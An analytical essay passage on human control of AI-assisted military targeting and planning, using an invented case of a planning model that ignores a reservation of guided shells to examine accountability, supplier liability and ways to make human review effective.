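Soldiers have good reasons to want faster decisions. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to a Russian drone unit, and that evacuating the wounded now takes one to three days. The enemy can keep firing while soldiers spend an hour checking a target. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. It is an autonomous weapon rather than decision support, but it illustrates how combat itself can limit the time for human review. Waiting for individual approvals during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths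 than letting the interceptor act under rules that people set beforehand.

The argument for speed is much weaker for a fixed building on a list drawn up before a war. A commander who wants speed against incoming drones doesn't necessarily need it against a compound that will still be there next week, and a headquarters can set different review times for the two kinds of target.

A second argument for speed is that software could do the routine work and leave people more time for difficult judgments. The War on the Rocks commentary gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who has been located by intelligence and is also in secret contact with people exploring a ceasefire. A strike would be lawful, but it would almost certainly end the talks, and he is about to move. Software can collect the facts quickly, but someone still has to decide whether killing him is worth losing the talks,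 and every minute saved on paperwork would leave more time for that decision. The commentary also proposes using AI to challenge the targeting process itself by continually testing recommendations for legal, ethical and strategic problems. Palantir's new checks in Maven are a modest version of this.

Commanders can use the time that software saves to review each target for longer or to strike more targets. Suppose a team works for ten hours and needs an hour to assemble the facts on each target and another hour to weigh them, so it handles five targets. If software cuts the assembly to six minutes, the team can spend 114 minutes weighing the facts on each of those five targets, but only six minutes on each if its commanders want 50. The officials' account of the opening assault on Iran suggests that at least some of the time saved there went into striking more targets.

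Critics doubt that human approval can keep up with AI targeting. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission examined the issue in Congress on 16 September 2026, at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre. None came from Central Command or Palantir, which are better placed to know how reviewers spent their time.

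### From target lists to operation plans

The targeting figures of 20 and 86 seconds don't transfer to a division planning a river crossing over hours or days. Both are for single targets, and a commander who approves one plan isn't working through a list of hundreds. Her staff can also rehearse the plan, wargame it and keep correcting it until the operation starts, whereas nobody can correct a missile strike afterwards. But a plan's chance of success is harder to check than what a building is used for.

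The way institutions create time pressure applies more readily to planning. A corps that halves its planning deadlines because software drafts quickly is doing what the Gaza sources accused their superiors of, and a staff that reports how many plans it produces will feel the same pressure to approve them. The misplaced trust at Minab could also recur, with planners assuming that the software has checked the age of every image while its supplier assumes that the planners have. Minab was partly a failure of planning, since the staff used Maven to shorten the work on target lists before the attack began.

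A slower process may not catch such an error. The wall between the school and the base was visible by 2017, an analyst recorded changes in 2019, and other people reviewed the building after that. A division with three days to plan could likewise overlook an engineer's survey of the riverbank if its planners never open the system that holds it.

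## Who answers for an AI-assisted plan

When carrying out an AI-assisted plan kills civilians, four kinds of accountability can follow. The armed forces can remove or discipline an officer, a criminal court can convict one, the state can bear responsibility under international law, and a legislature can question the government. Each requires different proof, and an officer's reliance on AI affects that proof in different ways.

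### Sixty shells

A division has to cross a river, and enemy mortars beside a village on the far bank can hit the crossing site. A planning model drafts a plan to destroy the mortars with 50 guided shells, which usually land within a few metres of their target. The depot holds 60, but a supply message reserves 36 of them for another division, which leaves 24. The model doesn't account for this limit. The staff then wargames the plan against a simulated enemy that runs on the same model. The game also treats all 60 shells as available, so they never run out.

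A major on the staff has 15 minutes to review the plan. He checks the routes and timings, finds nothing wrong and passes it. The plan includes a routine clause that lets the guns switch to ordinary shells if the guided ones run out. The general notices the clause, assumes it won't matter with 60 guided shells in stock, and signs. On the day, the guns run out of guided shells after 24 rounds. The crews, who can't see the village, follow the order and switch to ordinary shells. These can miss by a hundred metres or more at long range, and eleven villagers die.

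| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| General | Software had drafted the plan, the mortars were beside a village, and the guns could switch to ordinary shells | Banned ordinary shells near the village, or asked who had checked the stock |
| Major | The stock figure came from the software, and he could open the system that held the supply message | Called the supply section, or told the general that nobody had checked the figure |
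| Supplier | The model had dropped a written limit in 3 of 200 test plans, which the company reported to the army's test office | Added a separate check against supply messages, or warned users directly |
| Test office | The supplier's test result | Withheld approval until the supplier added a check, or put the warning into training; it approved the tool "for planning with human review" |
| State | It had shortened planning deadlines and cut supply staff while ordering units to use the tool | Kept the staff, set longer deadlines or paid for more testing |

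Nobody listed in the table knew that this plan contained the mistake. The supplier and the test office knew how often the model made such mistakes, but they never saw the plan. Nobody had told the general and the major, who did see it, about the test result.

### Four kinds of accountability

Accountability inside the armed forces can require the least proof. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, and a superior who loses confidence in the general can remove her without proving a crime. To convict her or the major of dereliction of duty, a prosecutor would have to show that the accused officer had a duty and failed to perform it. Under American military law, simple neglect can be enough. The major's reliance on the model helps him if the army taught him to trust its stock figures, and hurts him if his instructions required him to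 check them.

Command responsibility also has a narrower legal meaning. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States is not a party to the treaty. This liability applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Software can't commit a crime, and a major who overlooks a supply message probably hasn't committed a war crime either, so the general would not be liable under this rule even if she supervised him badly.

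Individual criminal liability for a war crime usually depends on what the accused knew and intended. The Rome Statute covers attacks that a person launches knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The general expected the guns to fire guided shells, so she probably lacked that knowledge. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness, which is what the UN mission found in the Minab school strike. Under that standard, a prosecutor would have to show that she knew the guns might well run out of guided shells and hit the village.

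The model's advice could help either side in a trial. If the screen showed an estimate of no civilian deaths, the general's lawyer has evidence of an honest mistake. If the screen showed a warning that nobody had verified the stock figure and the general clicked past it, the prosecutor has evidence that she knew of the risk. That evidence would be weak if the same warning appeared on every plan, because officers soon learn to dismiss it. For offences of negligence under national law, the prosecutor doesn't need to prove what the general knew. The court asks what a careful officer would have done, which depends partly on what her army had taught her about the tool.

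A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached an international obligation. Attribution is easy here because a state answers for its armed forces' conduct even when they exceed their orders. Attributing the supplier's conduct to the state would be harder, but the claimant doesn't need to do that because the army chose to use the model.

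The main dispute would be whether the army breached its obligations, in particular by failing to take feasible precautions. Lawyers generally judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. The supply message was in the division's files, so the state could not easily argue that the model's error was undetectable. Even a strong claim might bring the villagers' families little, because few courts can hear a case against a foreign state.

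Political oversight does not require proof of fault. A legislature can ask why the army cut its supply staff, and change the budget, even if everyone in the division obeyed the law. But legislators need information to do this. Lyngaas reports that some Democrats in Congress have pressed the Pentagon on whether AI was partly at fault in the Minab strike, and that the military has not yet published its report on the strike. The public has even less information. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but the newest version available to the public dates from 2018. In the invented case, an official could truthfully tell legislators that a human had approved the plan without telling them anything about the shells.

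### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The investigation of the eleven deaths could easily end without finding anyone to blame. The general didn't know about the limit, the major had no time, the supplier had reported the fault, the test office had required human review, and the officials who set the deadlines had never heard of the plan. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case where someone ought to answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for blame.

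*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites four causes of such gaps that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: many people are involved, software has bugs, people habitually blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it. All four could apply to the shells. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, adds that networked command systems can blur responsibility by spreading decisions across units.

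The gap is widest in criminal law, which requires proof of one person's state of mind, and much narrower in the other three kinds of accountability. Even if no one is guilty of a war crime, the general may still have been careless about the clause on ordinary shells, and the state is still responsible for what its army does. Several people can also share the blame for one mistake.

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone in a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

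One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

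Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, is closer to the invented case. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the rules leave only the pilots to blame. The test office's approval "for planning with human review" works the same way. Under its terms, whenever the model drops a supply limit, the error counts as the major's failure to review the plan and never as a failure of the tool.

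Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The blame went to the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had traced the fault, which the technicians had no way of seeing. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. Her evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often people misplace blame. She studies public perceptions rather than legal liability, and she accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made real mistakes.

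Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones need opposite corrections, because nobody receives enough blame in the first and one person receives too much in the second. If an army automatically punishes whoever signed the plan, it will always have someone to blame, but that person may have had little control. Excusing everyone who relied on approved software would protect that person but might leave nobody answerable for the deaths.

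### Answering for the choice of tool

On another view, neither problem is as serious as it looks, because a commander who chooses to rely on a tool is answerable for that choice. A driver who sets out knowing his brakes are worn is at fault for deciding to drive, even if he has no control once they fail. Similarly, the general didn't need to understand the model to ask whether anyone had checked its figures, or to plan without it.

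This argument works if she had a real choice and knew enough to make it. In the invented case, the army had ordered units to use the tool, cut the staff who could have planned without it, and kept the test result from her. She still chose to accept the clause on ordinary shells without checking the stock, and she should answer for that. But the officials who ordered the model's use made most of the decision to rely on it, so the argument makes them responsible too.

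The general can also be answerable without being guilty. She must explain to the families and her superiors why she trusted the figure, and a good explanation may clear her of blame. If she can't explain because nobody told her when the model fails, that is evidence against the people who should have told her.

### Accountability for the design

In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro argues that a person's power to override the machine is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because the person is short of time and information. He concludes that control belongs mainly at the design stage, and that accountability extends to the people who design, buy, test and authorise the system.

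Santoro gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van have to judge from its movements and surroundings whether it is dangerous. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He responds to the objection that combat is too varied for a model by arguing that an exhausted person may do no better in a new situation.

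Any method of judging whether the van is a threat must also balance missed threats against attacks on innocent people. Santoro wants political and military leaders to set that balance beforehand, in doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual decisions. He would grade blame as military law already does, by distinguishing mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault.

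In the invented case, the model dropped a limit in 1.5 percent of test plans. If that rate held in use, a general who signs ten plans a year would have about a 14 percent chance of receiving at least one with this fault. An army that writes 400 plans a year would have a 99.8 percent chance. The test office that approves the model for the whole army can therefore foresee the mistake much better than the general can, even though it can't tell which plan will contain it.

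But Santoro's case against overrides assumes that the operator has no more information than the system and is under extreme time pressure. The major could have gotten information the model lacked by making one phone call, and his superiors set his 15-minute limit. A plan for a river crossing usually leaves time for such a call. The argument about the van also has a gap, because even if engineers can build a cue into a model, the version the army bought may not have it. And rules of engagement can't settle every trade-off in advance, so someone still has to decide whether a particular crossing justifies the risk to a particular village.

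Patterns are also hard to detect. Suppose an update doubles the rate of dropped limits, from 1.5 to 3 percent of plans. A headquarters that writes 40 plans a month would still have about a 30 percent chance of having no dropped limits in the first month. Monitors would need to combine results from many headquarters, and someone would have to check each plan for missing limits.

The Pentagon's own oversight of design also has large gaps. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously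 monitor the system after deployment, a task Santoro gives to operators. The division that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are nonbinding guidance in a memo. The results don't refute Santoro's view of where accountability ought to lie, but they suggest that if the Pentagon relied less on human review today, it could not count on design oversight to compensate.

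### What an investigator needs

To divide responsibility for the shells, an investigator would have to reconstruct how the plan came about. Wei and Shu propose logging which model and version produced an output, the prompts, the rules that the output triggered, what people did with it and what happened afterwards. In the invented case, the investigator would need at least six records:

- The model's version and settings. The supplier may have replaced the model since, and a test of its successor could give a different result.
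- The inputs. If the model received the supply message, it dropped the limit. If it never did, the fault lies with whoever connected the data.
- The prompts, including instructions that the supplier or the army wrote and the major never saw. One of them might have told the model to count everything in the depot.
- The options not shown. The model may have drafted a plan that needed only 20 guided shells and ranked it too low to appear.
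- The user's changes. These would establish whether the model or the staff added the clause on ordinary shells.
- The time taken, along with the deadline. A plan open for two minutes out of an available two hours suggests carelessness, while a 15-minute limit points to the people who set it.

Rerunning the model isn't a good substitute for these records. If it drops the limit in 1.5 percent of runs, an investigator who runs it 50 times with identical inputs has a 47 percent chance of never seeing the mistake. Complete records can show that the major had a page open, but not whether he read it or what he thought.

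Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* finds that military AI could help investigators collect and preserve evidence but make it harder to assess. Small Wars Journal recommends that armies offset the opacity of such systems by recording who could challenge an output and any disagreement with it. If the major had doubted the stock figure and a superior had told him to move on, that record could protect him.

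### The inspector general's review

Investigators also have to learn that civilians died. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by that deadline.

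In February 2025, more than half of the programme's objectives were mostly complete. That month, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing parts of it. By April 2026 the Secretary of War had announced no decision, but much of the work had stopped anyway. The Army ended funding for a database of civilian-harm incidents, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. The inspector general also found earlier problems, including slow hiring and poor guidance. The database had been due to go into use in October 2025, but testers had found it unusable.

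Two findings matter especially for investigations. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions and information sources to consider. It had also not standardised how confident a commander must be in the intelligence before treating a target as positively identified. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

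The department disputes parts of this. Its policy chief said the department already complied with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan. The Joint Staff objected to several conclusions but, according to the inspector general, gave no new evidence. Both recommendations remained unresolved when the report came out.

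Other critics consider the report too mild. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called it a "whitewash" for playing down the damage to the programme, The Intercept (2026) reported in May. Just Security notes concerns about the office's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. In Congress, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers made a similar charge in a July letter to the defence secretary, according to The Intercept (2026).

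The inspector general reviewed civilian-harm work in general, not AI, so any conclusion about AI is an inference. Still, finding out whether AI-assisted attacks harm civilians more often requires reliable counts of the harm. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes with AI and 1,000 without, and 60 of the first group and 30 of the second kill civilians by mistake. That difference is unlikely to be a coincidence. But if investigators confirm only one incident in ten, they will have six cases and three. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time even if AI made no difference, so the army would have little evidence that strikes with AI were twice as likely to kill civilians by mistake.

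The shortage of data already affects what officials tell the public. The Intercept reported that, on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander who oversaw the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Adding a standard question about AI to every harm assessment would help only if someone carried out the assessments.

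### What suppliers answer for

The public argument over AI suppliers has mostly concerned what the military may do with their models. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier's power to restrict use depends on how the government buys the product, the type of contract and its terms. Crootof reports that Anthropic went to court over its designation as a supply chain risk. Hours after that designation, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said included the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. Neither limit determines who is liable when a model leaves out a supply message.

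Secrecy makes liability harder to establish. The army may classify the plan, and the supplier may treat the model's workings as a trade secret. Wei and Shu warn that if only the supplier can see how a model behaves, its users may be unable to reconstruct why it suppressed or changed an output. An investigator might then depend on the supplier for evidence against it. Small Wars Journal suggests giving appropriate authorities access without making all proprietary details public.

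American suppliers have less protection from lawsuits than some courts had given them. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army had approved his employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban, but its investigation held Fluor primarily responsible because the company had supervised him poorly. Winston Hencely, a soldier whom the bomb disabled, sued Fluor, and the lower courts blocked the suit because it arose from combat activities. In April the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), holding that contractors are protected only for conduct that the government ordered or authorised.

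The Supreme Court also restated an older test for equipment. A supplier is protected from claims over a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. This protection generally doesn't cover stock models or defects that the specifications didn't address.

*Hencely* wasn't about AI, but the same reasoning could apply to the planning model. If the army bought a general-purpose model under a contract that didn't mention supply limits, the supplier could hardly claim that the army had chosen the flaw. The supplier's report to the test office would count as a warning, but a warning is only one part of the legal test. The supplier would be in a stronger position if the army had specified that the model should read only the depot's stock table and the supplier had warned that the model could then miss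 reservations.

Without that protection, the supplier still isn't automatically liable. The villagers' families would have to find an American court willing to hear them and prove that a careless or defective design caused the deaths. They probably couldn't sue the US government instead, because federal law preserves its immunity from claims arising from combat in wartime. Their case against the supplier could also require sensitive combat documents and testimony, a concern the dissenting justices raised about such lawsuits, according to Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026). The report adds that Congress could block more of these suits or allow more.

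The general's signature could become the supplier's best defence. Under *Hencely*, a suit can still fail if it challenges what a court can fairly treat as the military's own decision. The supplier would argue that the general decided to attack and accepted the clause on ordinary shells. The families would reply that they were suing over the model's design, which she had no part in. If a court sided with the supplier, her approval would protect the company from liability for a fault it knew about and she didn't.

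## Ways to make human control effective

One phone call to the supply section would have exposed the mistake about the sixty shells. Most proposals for better human control aim to ensure that someone makes such a check, has time for it and can act on the result, while others aim to make the check unnecessary. Much of the support for these proposals comes from argument and experience rather than trials, and nearly all of them take staff time away from other work.

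### Before the staff gets the tool

Testing officers and software together shows how well the officers catch the software's mistakes, which testing the software alone can't show. Suppose a tool drafts ten flawed plans in every hundred, and officers normally catch eight out of ten flawed plans written by colleagues. The test office might expect two of the tool's flawed plans to get through. But if the same officers catch only three out of ten when the drafts are the software's fluent ones, seven get through.

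Davidovic calls for such joint tests, as well as tests in real conditions and tests by people who try to make the system fail. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled with 49 specialists, adds that testers should check whether users have the information and the power to make lawful decisions. It also warns against trusting vendors' claims too much. These recommendations come from argument and expert opinion. The DASH experiments tested people and tools together, but the published results describe the options they produced and don't report how often battle managers caught a tool's mistakes.

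Joint tests take up trained officers' time, and the AutoPractices researchers want armies to retest after every update. That conflicts with the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of their release. If a joint test takes three weeks, the test office has nine days left to prepare it, analyse the results and fix any problems.

Officers also need to see the tool fail. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break models in training before using them in operations. For example, a trainer could bury the reservation of 36 shells in a supply message and have officers check whether the model's plan respects it. Amoroso and colleagues want training to foster "reflective skepticism" instead of just familiarity with procedures, partly to correct the inflated ideas about AI that officers get from marketing.

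The evidence on training is thin. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but their education may not be the reason. The Donovan team adopted a flawed plan even though the organisers had discouraged it from using AI, so a general warning may achieve little. Showing officers a specific failure might work better, though neither Wilcox and Metcalf nor Amoroso and colleagues report a trial of this. Training that shows only failures could teach officers to reject good plans, so trainers would need to include cases in which the software is right and the staff is wrong.

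Amoroso and colleagues also propose defining who is responsible for what, from design through to use. This addresses what reportedly went wrong before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence but Palantir did not consider that its job. A headquarters could name the officer who checks the date of every image that a plan depends on. Naming an officer is easy, but if that officer has no time for the check, it only settles who will be blamed for a mistake.

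An army can also bar the tool from some tasks. The AutoPractices researchers recommend setting such boundaries before development begins, and asking whether routine use would erode people's skills. They leave the details to each army. In planning, the limits could depend on how well the staff can check an output before acting on it, as in this example.

| Planning task | How the staff can check the output | Possible limit |
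|---|---|---|
| Fuel and march tables | Recalculate a few entries | Software does the work and an officer checks a sample |
| Enemy strength | Compare it with a source outside the system | Software makes an estimate, but the intelligence section confirms any figure that could change the plan |
| Courses of action | Rehearse and wargame them | Software drafts only after the staff has outlined its own |
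| Criteria weights and acceptable risk | There is no correct answer to check against | The commander sets them without a recommendation |

The army gives up speed on the restricted tasks, including some that the tool would have done well. But staffs may at least follow a clear rule, as the Donovan team apparently did until it was allowed to use AI.

### While the staff is planning

To reduce anchoring, officers can write down their own assessment before they open the software. The US Army's process already requires the commander to analyse the mission separately from the staff. Each staff section could likewise take fifteen minutes to record its estimate of the enemy, the greatest risk and a rough plan. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners more generally to think about a problem before "running it by" the AI, and then to treat its output as a guide to their own blind spots.

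They base this advice on their exercises, not on a comparison of staffs that did and didn't follow it. The Donovan team shows why the written part may matter, since Wilcox and Metcalf don't mention the team having its own plan to compare with the machine's. But officers who write first may become attached to their draft and accept the software's advice only where it agrees. If several sections write separately, the commander can investigate their disagreements before consulting the machine. Writing first also keeps officers in practice at drafting.

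A second team or a different model can then test the plan. As with simulated enemies and umpires, this helps most if the second team has information the first lacked, such as the patrol's original report.

A second model may add little to software costs, but someone has to resolve the disagreements between the two. If they produce 200 assumptions about a river crossing and differ on a tenth of them, an officer who spends six minutes on each difference needs two hours. She can save time by starting with the differences that would change the plan. Epstein's umpire experiment is a reason not to let a majority of models settle the differences, because a panel of four models departed from the fixed rules about as often as a single model did.

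Commanders can't question evidence or options they don't know about, so several proposals would show them more of both. Wei and Shu want software to label each piece of data with its origin and reliability, record uncertainty, and show users which model, version and rules shaped an output. The most useful display for a plan might list only the five assumptions that would ruin it if they were wrong, with the source and date of each. For discarded options, a commander could look at the best rejected plan for each crossing site and the reason the software dropped it, since nobody will read all 297 rejected plans.

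Giving users more information doesn't guarantee that they catch more errors. In the Israeli targeting experiment, more detail made participants more willing to approve strikes based on AI intelligence, but not necessarily better at spotting bad ones. Amoroso and colleagues warn against overloading users with irrelevant detail. To find out which details help, designers would have to measure how many flaws officers catch with each display, rather than ask which display they prefer.

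Amoroso and colleagues propose designing systems for high-stakes decisions to slow people down, or to flag situations in which they are likely to rely on the system too much. The AutoPractices researchers also include limits on the speed of decision-making as a way to let humans intervene. Extra time achieves nothing without a check, so software in a headquarters could withhold approval of any plan that involves firing near civilians until a named officer has checked two critical assumptions.

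Amoroso and colleagues report no trial of the pause, and whether it helps depends on how many plans are flawed. Suppose a half-hour wait gives enemy reserves time to arrive and causes 2 extra failures in every 100 crossings. If 10 of the 100 plans have a fatal flaw and the check catches 40 percent of them, the pause prevents 4 failures and is worth the delay. If only 3 plans have a fatal flaw, it prevents about 1 failure and causes 2. An army therefore can't justify a pause for every decision, and there may be no time for one against an incoming missile. Amoroso and colleagues want their measures in a treaty or, failing that, in national manuals, because they expect competition for speed to weaken voluntary restraint.

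Wilcox and Metcalf suggest that if the AI begins to weaken the staff's understanding of the plan, officers should stop using it and work unaided until they understand the plan again. They reason that a person, not the machine, will brief the plan and be responsible for the consequences. But officers who no longer understand a plan may not realise it. A commander could test for this by switching off the screen during a briefing and asking, for example, why the second battalion crosses before the engineers. The test takes a few minutes, but if the staff answer badly, recovering could take hours.

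### After the commander approves

Logs let investigators reconstruct how a plan was made and can also help improve the next one. The AutoPractices researchers want users to collect data during operations, as an aircraft's black box does, and report what they learn to testers. Someone then has to compare the results with the original risk assessment and decide whether to keep, update, pause or retire the system. Storing the logs probably costs much less than employing analysts to read them, but without those analysts, an army could keep repeating a fault that its logs had recorded.

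Logs that record what people did with each output, as Wei and Shu propose, also let an army review overrides, but it has to be careful about which decisions it reviews. In the earlier example of 100 plans, the careful reviewer wrongly rejected five sound plans and approved one flawed one, while her colleague approved everything, including three flawed plans. If the army examines only overrides, it will find five mistakes by the careful reviewer and none by her colleague. Officers would soon learn that approving plans is safer for their careers.

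Reviewing a random sample of approvals as well would be fairer, but it would find few flaws. An inspector who examines ten of the colleague's 100 approvals has only a 27 percent chance of picking at least one of the three flawed plans. Even then, he may not recognise the flaw.

Planted flaws avoid both problems, because the organisers of an exercise know where the flaws are. They could take a set of sound plans, choose some at random, and make one rely on an outdated image, another on a stock of shells that is already reserved, and a third on a bridge too weak for tanks. The staff must be able to find each flaw with the information and time they have, or the test will measure luck. Organisers would record both the flaws that officers catch and the unaltered plans they wrongly reject, and then explain the results to the officers.

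The experiments with cadets and gunners already used deliberately wrong advice, so the method works for small tasks, but it is harder to apply to full plans. An invented flaw may be easier to spot than the model's real ones, so organisers should copy mistakes from the logs. Officers who expect planted flaws may also look harder than usual, which makes a good score weaker evidence than a bad one. If staffs miss most planted flaws even when they expect them, an army has strong grounds to doubt their review in war.

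Planted flaws could also supply the evidence that the other measures lack. Suppose writing an assessment first raises detection from 50 to 80 percent. An army would need about 39 planted flaws with the measure and 39 without it to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With three flaws per exercise, that takes 26 exercises, or more if staffs tend to catch or miss all the flaws in an exercise. One division couldn't run that many, but an army that pools results from all its headquarters might.

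### Building control into the system

Individual checks can conflict or leave gaps, so some writers propose designs for the whole system. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University outline one called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. They describe five levels of autonomy and the human involvement each requires. Software that shapes courses of action belongs to the second level, where people must question its assumptions and logic. The design also includes mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, transparent outputs and auditable logs.

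They developed the idea the following month in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that a veto at the end comes too late, because algorithms have already narrowed the options, and that approving every step would slow the process. They therefore propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that guide the software throughout.

The mathematics borrows from signal processing. A(f) represents the AI's behaviour, separated into components by how quickly they change. Slow components include the commander's intent and standing policy, and fast ones include reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each component to produce the governed behaviour S(f), which on the simplest reading is W(f) × A(f). At the river, the aim of holding the far bank might keep its full weight of 1, while the tendency to reroute units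 after every new sighting might get 0.3.

Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of an intention or where 0.3 would come from, and one of their captions defines S(f) as supervisory constraints instead of behaviour. They also report no test. For now, the formula is more useful as a metaphor than as a specification.

Software can apply a commander's order as a constraint or as a weight in a plan's score. If the commander forbids ordinary shells near the village, software that treats this as a constraint discards any plan that uses them. If it applies the order as a penalty of 10 points, a plan that gains 12 points for speed still wins. A constraint is safer when the commander is sure of what she wants, but it can rule out the only workable plan in a situation she didn't foresee. In April, Annett and Giordano wanted to preserve human judgment within the decision loop,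 but by May they emphasized designing the environment in which decisions happen. An army could do both if the commander, and not just an engineer, sets the limits that express her intent.

Wei and Shu's design mainly addresses a state's reliance on its AI supplier. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over policy, the routing of tasks between models, versions, constraints, audits and final action. A supplier's model may summarise intelligence or suggest options, but a state-owned software layer controls where its output goes and which checks apply. All models deliver their output in a common format, so the state can swap one for another, return to an earlier version or fall back on a more limited mode if a supplier withdraws.

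Their design also requires outputs to be contestable, meaning that authorised people can reject one without breaking the rest of the workflow. This supports the freedom to refuse, because a tired commander has a reason to accept a plan if rejecting it also deletes the fuel tables and movement orders attached to it. Ambiguous or high-stakes cases go to a higher level of review, and no output can trigger an attack by itself.

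A state can own every layer of the software and still give its generals too little time to read a plan. Replaceable models also have drawbacks, because the army has to test and maintain at least two of them, and officers who have learned how one model fails may not recognise the faults of its replacement. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual rather than experimental. They withhold the details of their proprietary system, so outsiders can't fully evaluate it.

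The AutoPractices Project offers a checklist of 54 practices that its researchers, led by Bode, gathered through surveys, interviews and workshops. They define human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system does, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. They sorted most of the practices into nine stages, from before development to retirement, with some recurring at several stages. Eleven belong to the period before development, which fits Bode's objection to placing a human only at the end.

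Many of the practices are familiar from other military systems. The toolkit helps armies find missing safeguards, but it is less useful for choosing between two safeguards when they can afford only one. It notes that armies differ in resources and that AI agents will probably require changes to some practices.

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) published a broad technical report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control over AI-based Systems* (2025). Human systems integration means designing equipment together with its users, their training and their procedures. GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) dates the report's release to 14 January. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the research group found wide agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but not on what it involves in practice. The group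 treats control as part of a complex system of people and technology rather than a simple attribute, so adding an override button would not be enough. Measuring control remains a problem, and the STO called for robust ways to evaluate it in its summary of a symposium on information warfare. Planted flaws could partly meet that need.

### Where human judgment cannot do the job

Davidovic doubts that measures like these can keep human judgment effective once AI agents select the evidence. She considers banning LLM agents from data fusion and battle management in the kill chain, but thinks a ban is unrealistic because they are already spreading. She mainly advises against making human judgment central to safety where it can't be effective. She calls a human signature in such cases "window dressing" and says it can do harm by drawing attention away from measures that would work.

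In the example of the sixty shells, the test office has little reason to pay for an automatic check of reserved stock as long as it counts the major's review as the safeguard. Davidovic wants guardrails in parts of the system that no LLM interprets. Ordinary code could block any plan that uses more shells than the depot has unreserved. This check would be equally reliable at any hour, which no one can guarantee of the major's review.

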